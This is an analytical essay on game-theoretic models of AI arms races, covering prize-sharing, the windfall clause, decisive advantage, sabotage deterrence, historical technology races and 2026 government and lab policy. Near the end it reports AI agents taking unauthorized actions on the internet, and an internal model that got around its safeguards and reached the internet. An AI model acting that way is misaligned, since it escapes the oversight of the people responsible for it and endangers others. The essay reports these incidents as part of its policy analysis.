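The larger problem for military AI is enforcement, because the players in Tan's model are sovereign states and no authority can hold their money and confiscate it against their will. Tan also concedes that a state expecting total dominance might be willing to forfeit the money.

His other proposal is to share the prize. If the second state receives a share S of it, deploying first is better only when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)). The threshold reaches the level that is best for both states together when

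S = pD/(I + 2pD).

In the example, the second state would need 40 per cent of the prize if D were 100 and 49 per cent if D were 1,000. With an equal split, neither state would ever go first, however valuable and safe the technology was. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay because the world could recover from a delay but not from ruin.

### The windfall clause

Bova and colleagues examine a form of prize-sharing called a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this clause, firms promise to donate a large share of their profits to good causes if AI makes those profits extremely large. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

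The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. How much the teams mind depends on the causes. The authors measure this by donation enmity, w, which is 0 if a team values the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the teams' behaviour exactly as if it had reduced their enmity from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

Lower enmity makes the leader more careful in the public-information race. Take the earlier example of a leader 0.3 ahead of a rival, with enmity at 1, and suppose donation enmity is 0.4:

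| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **50%** | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| **80%** | 0.29 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by giving away four fifths of the prize, because without the clause it would have a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster and winning nothing.

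Bova and colleagues also ask whether teams would sign the clause before learning their capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 2, they would agree to give away the whole prize if donation enmity were no higher than about 0.4. This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because the teams then have so little to lose that even a poor use of the money is better than no clause. In the worked example, with an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1.5, their formula gives a limit of 0.76.

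A team would gain even more if others signed and it didn't, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs. They find that teams usually still prefer having the clause after learning their positions, although a leader already at total safety would rather keep its prize.

This shows that firms have reason to stay in the agreement while they race, but not that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state that had gained a decisive strategic advantage would have even less reason to fear a court.

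The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is reasonable for money but not for military superiority. A state can't share its superiority with a rival and still be superior, so it can only offer compensation from the absolute benefits of AI. In the two-state example at the start, where AI brought each state 50 points of absolute benefit and superiority was worth another 30, the winner would have to hand over at least 24.4 points to make cutting safety unprofitable. If superiority were worth 50, it would have to hand over 44.4, nearly all of its absolute benefit.

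Providing such compensation during the race would reduce the problem of trust. In the pact that Stafford and Trager modelled, for example, the laggard can see whether it is receiving the leader's discoveries and can start racing again if the leader stops sharing them, provided the laggard hasn't fallen too far behind to catch up.

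## Would a lead in AI give a decisive military advantage?

The race models assign a value to winning without specifying what the winner could do with its AI. At the highest enmity the loser ends up with nothing, which fits a decisive strategic advantage. A lead in AI would give such an advantage only if the leader could turn it into military power, that power could defeat a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate, and the lead lasted long enough for the leader to use it. A lead that fails any of these conditions may still be valuable, but a rival could tolerate it, which corresponds to lower enmity in the models.

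### Turning AI into military power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, describes how a lead could become overwhelming. Its scenario begins with a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does AI research 100 times as fast as a human. On paper that equals a million researchers, but the scenario assumes only a tenfold speedup overall, which leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks. Even at that rate, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

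A state that controlled this process could use it to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example by suddenly destroying a country's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn nuclear deterrence, leaving rivals as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors.

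Armed forces change more slowly than research, however. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI advances were rather unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so an AI that designs a better drone can't also mass-produce it.

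In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives anyone an absolute advantage. He thinks some fields, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate results. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect AI to reorder world politics, but perhaps more slowly than some enthusiasts claim.

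Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks, even during wars. That record mostly reflects what human hackers could do, so it is weak evidence about AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities by itself. But a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid still leaves the country with its weapons.

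### Defeating a nuclear rival

A nuclear state deters attack by making sure that some of its weapons would survive and strike back, which strategists call a secure second strike. It hides these weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal where the submarines are, pinpoint every mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike.

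The political scientist James Fearon thinks a lead in AI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. He makes this argument in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. According to the editors' introduction, Fearon says that such an attack would be extremely complex and that the attacker couldn't test its plan under real conditions. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, systems disconnected from any network, and other ways of delivering its weapons. In his view, even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

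A disarming strike can fail even when each launcher is very likely to be destroyed. Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average two would survive, and the attacker would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. It would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per launcher to raise that chance to 90 per cent.

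This calculation assumes that the launchers succeed or fail independently. A cyberattack that disabled the whole command network at once would greatly change the odds, so it is probably a greater threat to deterrence than better submarine detection. But the attacker could not find out whether it had worked without starting the war.

Missile defence has a poor record. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to intercept nuclear missiles, could not produce an impenetrable defence despite heavy spending.

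Rendall and colleagues are less reassured by Fearon's argument. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and they argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is a good reason not to be certain about superintelligence, but it is not a reason to expect a first strike to succeed, and a government would need great confidence in its AI before risking its own cities. For AI short of superintelligence, Fearon's argument seems much stronger than theirs.

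Nuclear weapons protect only the countries that have them and allies that can rely on them. Other countries could lose everything to a rival with subnuclear dominance, so for them enmity could be close to 1 even if Fearon is right.

### Keeping the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may depend on the size of the gap in AI capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, in which case building AGI first would not be enough to guarantee dominance. They say advocates of racing seem instead to imagine a capability level at which AI dominates anything weaker, even a system only one level behind.

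A large lead may also be hard to gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner's argument that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up. A laggard can also distil a leading model by training its own system on that model's answers.

A rival could also catch up through theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and are very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 through a few months of quick fixes.

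Copying also happens openly, because anyone can download open models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these trail the best models by about four months.

Fast copying is a strong objection to a lasting lead if AI progresses at its ordinary pace, but a weaker one if AI greatly speeds up its own development. During the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the ordinary rate. A thief also gets only the model, not the chips to run it, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as on how capable its AI is.

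Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rapid acceleration also makes people more likely to lose control of the leading system. If that happened, neither the leading state nor anyone else would have a decisive advantage.

### What a smaller prize does to the models

The earlier example of two states, in which AI brings each 50 points of absolute benefit, shows how these doubts affect enmity. If superiority is worth 50 points when the lead is decisive and 5 when it isn't, enmity is 1 if the lead is sure to be decisive and 0.18 if it is sure not to be.

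A government might give each of the three steps the same chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The table shows the resulting enmity and its effect on two of the games. In the first game, a state decides whether to race against a rival that holds back, and if it races, it wins 90 per cent of the time. In the second, two evenly matched states know each other's capability and choose their safety levels, and the decisiveness of the race, m, is 10.

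| Chance of each step succeeding | Chance that the lead is decisive | Enmity | Racing alone pays up to a risk of | Risk of disaster between evenly matched rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 100% | 1 | 44% | 80% |
| **90%** | 73% | 0.86 | 38% | 77% |
| **70%** | 34% | 0.58 | 25% | 66% |
| **50%** | 13% | 0.35 | 15% | 43% |

A government that gives each of the three steps an even chance should accept only about a third as much danger before racing alone as one that is certain of them all. Doubt about the prize helps less once two close rivals are racing. They still cut a great deal of safety for a prize with only a one-in-eight chance of being decisive, because a small lead remains likely to win the race.

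In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the level of disaster harm needed to make countries pause also falls as the winner's advantage, W, shrinks. For two equal countries in a race where luck plays little part, the harm needed to make a mutual pause stable falls from 1.6 in a winner-take-all race to 0.8 when W is 0.7 and 0.3 when W is 0.5. The harm needed to make a country pause while its rival races falls from 8.9 to 5.9 and 3.9. A mutual pause is therefore much easier to sustain if countries believe the winner's advantage is smaller, but pausing alone still makes sense only if a disaster would be very harmful.

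Enmity is also lower when a lead is temporary. Suppose permanent superiority is worth 50 points and a state discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Four months of superiority is then worth less than 1 point, and enmity is 0.03. Five years is worth 11 points, with an enmity of 0.36, and twenty years is worth 32 points, with an enmity of 0.77.

These figures apply to a state that benefits from its superiority only while it lasts. A state that could use four months of superiority to disarm its rival permanently would gain the whole prize. A short lead is therefore much less valuable than a long one only if the rival's nuclear forces or other defences can prevent this.

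### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts as half of an argument that racing isn't in any country's interest. The other half is that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. They start with payoffs that represent the case for racing, then change them in two steps:

| | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
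| **The case for racing** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting more of the dangers** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting the decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for mutual racing because they see several routes to catastrophe. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear war, the abuse of power and an AI that escapes its makers' control. They add that rapid change might wear down institutions until they collapse, or that competition might lead people to hand over control to AI bit by bit. Technical research on making AI obey its makers addresses only the danger of an AI escaping control. The other dangers need laws, treaties and other social responses that take time to develop.

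Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the argument that going slowly also delays safety research. They argue that faster development leaves less time for that research at each stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system also do little good if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop.

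Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a state never does worse by racing, although they are technically right that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. If its rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3, a state would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too.

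The rest of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case doesn't depend on this table. They decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. A state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself, and can make it less likely by offering cooperation or threatening reprisals. They also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case for holding back.

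Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, group the dangers of a race into three: a rival might overtake the country that started it, the race might lead to war, or everyone might lose control of the technology. Their discussion of war adds a problem that the race models mostly leave out. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count aircraft and missiles, so both sides may enter a crisis believing they would win. One side may also have suffered a cyberattack without noticing.

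Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would let it use some of that lead for safety. The 2013 race model partly supports him, because when information is public, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. But the leader needs a large gap, which is hard to open for the reasons above, and it has to want safety once it is ahead. They doubt that the current American administration does. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not start a war to stop the United States from getting superintelligence.

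### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rivals would respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage. If a state built a vastly more powerful AI and kept control of it, its rivals would be at its mercy, and if it lost control, they would still be in danger. Either way, they have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that the AI superpowers are already in it.

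A state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then covertly damaging a training run by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. It would then turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. It would launch missiles at the data centre only if all of these failed, and wider hostilities would be the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, but they say a state can't protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, cost much more, and leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

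A credible threat of sabotage makes racing less worthwhile. In the version of the game where nobody builds the technology unless somebody races, suppose a safe victory is worth 1, the present situation 0.9, and a disaster 0. If racing carries a 4 per cent risk of disaster, a lone racer expects 0.96, so it should race. If its rival had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, and sabotage only returned the racer to the present situation, it would expect 0.912. That is still more than 0.9, so it should still race.

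Stopping the project is therefore not quite enough to deter a race, because the racer loses nothing by trying. The racer must also suffer a loss, such as a ruined data centre. In this example the loss must exceed 0.015. If the chance of stopping the project were only 50 per cent, it would have to exceed 0.06.

A rival must also be willing to carry out the threat even though it could lead to nuclear war. If we count a nuclear war as 0, like a disaster, and keep the other numbers the same, the rival's willingness depends on its enmity:

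| Rival's enmity | Highest risk of nuclear war at which sabotage is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| **1** | any risk |
| **0.5** | 41% |
| **0.2** | 12% |
| **0.1** | 3% |

The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is most credible when states believe that the winner takes everything. If a lead in AI would not be decisive, a state has much less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centre, although its rival also has less reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. Each must think that its rivals see advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or decisive.

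Even so, Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He argues that their intelligence about each other's progress would probably be too poor to justify a war, that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that a state that had already reached superintelligence could block the attack. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

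Mazarr also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. If each watched the other for signs of a breakthrough, a misreading could start a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these problems. They want states to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, place large data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They also propose inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, perhaps done by AI that reports only whether a site complies.

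It is unclear how long cyberattacks would remain an option, because AI could help developers fix weaknesses in their own systems and detect sabotage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. If covert methods stopped working, only missiles would be left. More efficient algorithms and distributed training would also reduce the need for large data centres, so MAIM could delay advanced AI but probably not stop it for good. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

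### Riding out a rival's lead

Some RAND researchers want to make a rival's lead less dangerous instead of preventing it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep the country's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

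Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. Above all, they would protect themselves by dispersing and defending AI facilities, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to keep running during an attack. The aim is for a state to be able to retaliate even after a rival's breakthrough, as nuclear powers could after a first strike during the Cold War.

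In the models, preparation lowers enmity by raising the loser's payoff. In the earlier example, winning is worth 80 points, losing 20 and a disaster 0, so enmity is 0.75. If preparation raised the value of losing to 40, enmity would fall to 0.5. Unlike sabotage, preparation doesn't require a state to detect a rival's breakthrough in time or to threaten a war. A state can also prepare without an agreement, and doing so reduces what the leader could gain by attacking.

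Hiding and dispersing data centres protects them but makes them harder to inspect, so a rival might suspect a secret project. It would also remove targets that MAIM depends on. A country that invests heavily to avoid falling behind may look to its rival as if it is racing to win.

Resilience against an AI disaster would reduce the damage but, less obviously, it would also give states more reason to risk one. If preparation left each state with 10 points after a disaster as well as 40 after a defeat, enmity would be 0.57 instead of 0.5, because a disaster would be less frightening compared with losing. If preparation softened only the disaster, enmity would be higher than with no preparation at all.

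## Do real races show safety traded for speed?

The models predict that a competitor takes fewer precautions than it would without a rival. Testing this against a real race requires knowing how much safety effort the competitor made and how much it would have made alone. Historians have seldom measured the actual effort, and nobody can observe what it would have been without a rival. The available evidence is a few historical cases, some experiments and exercises, and the recent behaviour of governments and AI companies.

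Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model of a race between two states to several twentieth-century technology races. They present the cases as illustrations and chose them after developing the model, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the cases without knowing which ones would fit.

### The atomic bomb

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay to allow more calculations and tests. The project's scientists showed that such a reaction was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945.

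Of all the historical dangers, this one is closest to the disaster in the race models, because it would have killed everyone, including the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to press on partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. They say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 *Newsweek* article, published two years after Roosevelt's death. Einstein was talking about whether to build the bomb, not how carefully to build it.

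Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that safety became a lower priority as the race grew more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and by 1944 the project was using 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP.

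They infer from this that spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance. They cite the decision to go ahead with Trinity as evidence but give no figure for safety spending. Safety's share of a growing budget can shrink even while spending on safety rises every year. Open publication shows that the physicists were not yet guarding a lead, but it doesn't measure safety.

If the scientists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at one in a million, racing would be rational even in the most cautious example given earlier, in which a state already enjoys 99 per cent of the value of victory and should accept a risk of up to 1 per cent. A government with no rival might also have run the test if it considered the danger negligible, so we can't infer from the decision how much the race mattered.

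Germany also dropped out of the race before the test. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. In the 2013 model, a team without a rival takes every precaution. The project carried on, however, and Ellsberg claims that it kept taking unnecessary risks during this period. Other motives seem to have played a part. The United States was still fighting Japan, so it had reason to hurry whoever was ahead in physics, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Attributing all the project's haste to the race with Germany therefore overstates that race's effect.

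In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory caused an outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that killed over 100 people, by Emery-Xu and colleagues' count (they misdate it to 1982). They also report that Soviet biologists, like the Manhattan Project's scientists, gave their rival's potential to catch up as a reason for favouring performance over safety.

The Soviet biological weapons program is better evidence than the atomic bomb, since it combines a stated motive with a real accident. But the accident harmed the Soviet Union rather than its rival. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, so if Soviet biologists were racing in the 1970s, their rival had officially stopped competing.

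### Missiles, satellites and a hidden programme

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four other cases by what the rivals knew and how far the laggard was behind a capable leader. They label the risk in each as high or low. The last column here shows what kind of evidence stands behind the label:

| Case | Information about capabilities | Gap | Risk, as labelled | What the evidence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
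| **Intercontinental missiles, 1950s** | private | large | high | numbers of missiles |
| **Space race** | public | small | high | launch dates and a failed launch |
| **South Africa's nuclear weapons** | private | small | low | secrecy and the number of bombs |
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | public | large | low | which countries stayed out of the race |

None of the four includes a measure of how much safety anyone gave up. The table also has only one case for each combination, so it can't separate the effect of information from the other differences between missiles, satellites and bombs.

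The missile case does show how wrong a government can be about its position. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States responded with a rapid buildup. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

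The buildup continued after the discovery. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, over 95 per cent of them produced after it learned that it was ahead. Some were presumably on order already, but fear of being behind can't account for all of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American strategy risky, but a missile count measures the kind of waste that Frank described in his two rival nations, and doesn't show whether engineers took fewer precautions. To find that out, we would need records of testing or accidents from before and after 1957.

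Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a clearer example of news about a rival changing a programme's pace. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite, partly because his government underestimated Soviet progress. He reversed that decision after the Soviet launch in October 1957. An American launch failed in December and another succeeded in January, four months after Sputnik. Haste may well have caused the December failure, which destroyed an American rocket but put nobody in the Soviet Union in danger.

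South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission weapons.) The government put secrecy ahead of speed because it feared isolation or retaliation. Its rivals didn't race to catch up because they didn't know how far it had got, which supports the argument that concealment can prevent a race.

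The label "small gap" is harder to accept because South Africa was far behind the superpowers and far ahead of its neighbours, so it is unclear which close rival it would have provoked. It also refused to let international inspectors into its reactors. This secrecy avoided alarming rivals, but it also prevented outsiders from judging how safe the programme was.

### Race games and crisis exercises

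In an experiment, researchers can at least record every choice between safety and speed. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants from 172 pairs.

An unsafe choice moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of one. It also earned 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival, or 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two companies split them if they tied. A winner that suffered a setback lost everything, and the chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe steps, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

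The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The first failure is surprising given the payoffs. Over nine rounds against a rival who always plays safe, a participant who also always plays safe can expect 59 units. One who always plays unsafe can expect 109 units when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 49 when it is 60 per cent and 12 when it is 90 per cent. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent therefore cut the expected payoff of always playing unsafe by about three quarters, but it had no significant effect on how often people chose unsafe steps.

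The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. When the race was level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 per cent. That would turn an even chance of choosing the unsafe step into a chance of about 65 per cent.

The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker. When both participants had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is barely significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out first-round choices. When a participant had just played unsafe against a safe rival, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play.

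The researchers found these patterns after their own predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as causes. They also kept the competition the same in every group, so no participant developed the technology without a rival. The results therefore show something about how people behave during a race, but not whether racing made them less careful. A version with a shared disaster and a group of solo developers would test the models much more directly.

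RAND's crisis exercises deal with the beliefs of people closer to policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advise the US President, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. They first hear from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for the government's support.

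Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

In the terms of the race models, the first two groups saw high enmity or a low risk of disaster, and the third saw a high risk, so their advice differed in the direction the models predict. But participants already held these beliefs, and distrust of China may lead a person both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favor aggressive policies. The scenario also started with China racing, the situation in which restraint is hardest in the models.

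Some of the advice would speed up American AI without removing any safety tests. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to government data. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead in AGI would last, which suggests that even people inclined to race were unsure what they would gain.

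### What governments have said and done

The US Department of War (2026) has made this tradeoff official policy. In an AI strategy dated 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He said military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and called the speed of adoption a decisive factor.

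Hegseth ordered the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made a supplier's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The strategy lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible blockers, and under it officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war.

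Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of each system's effect on missions. But a commander who reports deployment speed every month and has a board to remove obstacles has an obvious reason to test less.

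This is strong evidence of a government's intentions, and of the reasoning that arms race models attribute to governments. It is weaker evidence of a race to the precipice, because Hegseth was mainly concerned with adopting AI models that companies had already released. He also left "imperfect alignment" undefined. If it means a system that misidentifies targets or gives commanders bad advice, much of the harm would fall on American forces, who would gain from better testing whatever their adversaries did. An order to move faster also doesn't show how much testing the armed forces have dropped since.

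The same government has also negotiated limits with China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

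Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

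Bessent's distinction describes the pledge fairly. The pledge limits how the two armed forces use AI but leaves them free to develop it as fast as they like. Having a person approve a major operation takes little time, and governments have their own reasons to want control over their weapons, so neither side gives up much relative strength by agreeing. It is also hard to see how either government could check whether a human had approved the other's decision.

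The rivalry over who is ahead intensified. Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The incident channel, which so far is only an agreement to talk, may matter more than the pledge, because a government that hears quickly about a rival's accident has less reason to assume the worst.

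### Companies that slowed down

The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 is evidence about commercial races. Companies compete mostly for money, which several winners can share, and a company that falls behind doesn't risk military conquest. So even if companies can slow down, states may not be able to.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February. Under the new version, the company no longer promises to pause development when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the 2013 model with public information, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

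In September, however, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies had temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models when an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI says this pause hurt it competitively.

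These pauses count against the strongest form of Tan's argument that a frightening accident would not slow a race by itself. But they fit his idea of a private liability quite well. The incidents exposed the companies to lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, and those consequences fall on the company whose agents misbehave, whatever its rivals do.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model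 that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (details in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

As a rough estimate from Gan's model of three laboratories, a six-week delay would reduce a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 per cent if it were level with two rivals, and its expected payoff by about 4 per cent. A laboratory that cared only about its payoff would accept the delay only if the same delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster by about 12 per cent in relative terms. Anthropic may therefore expect a large gain in safety, care about more than its own payoff, or think a short delay reduces that payoff less than the model implies.

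The real delay is also only partial, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and makes up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

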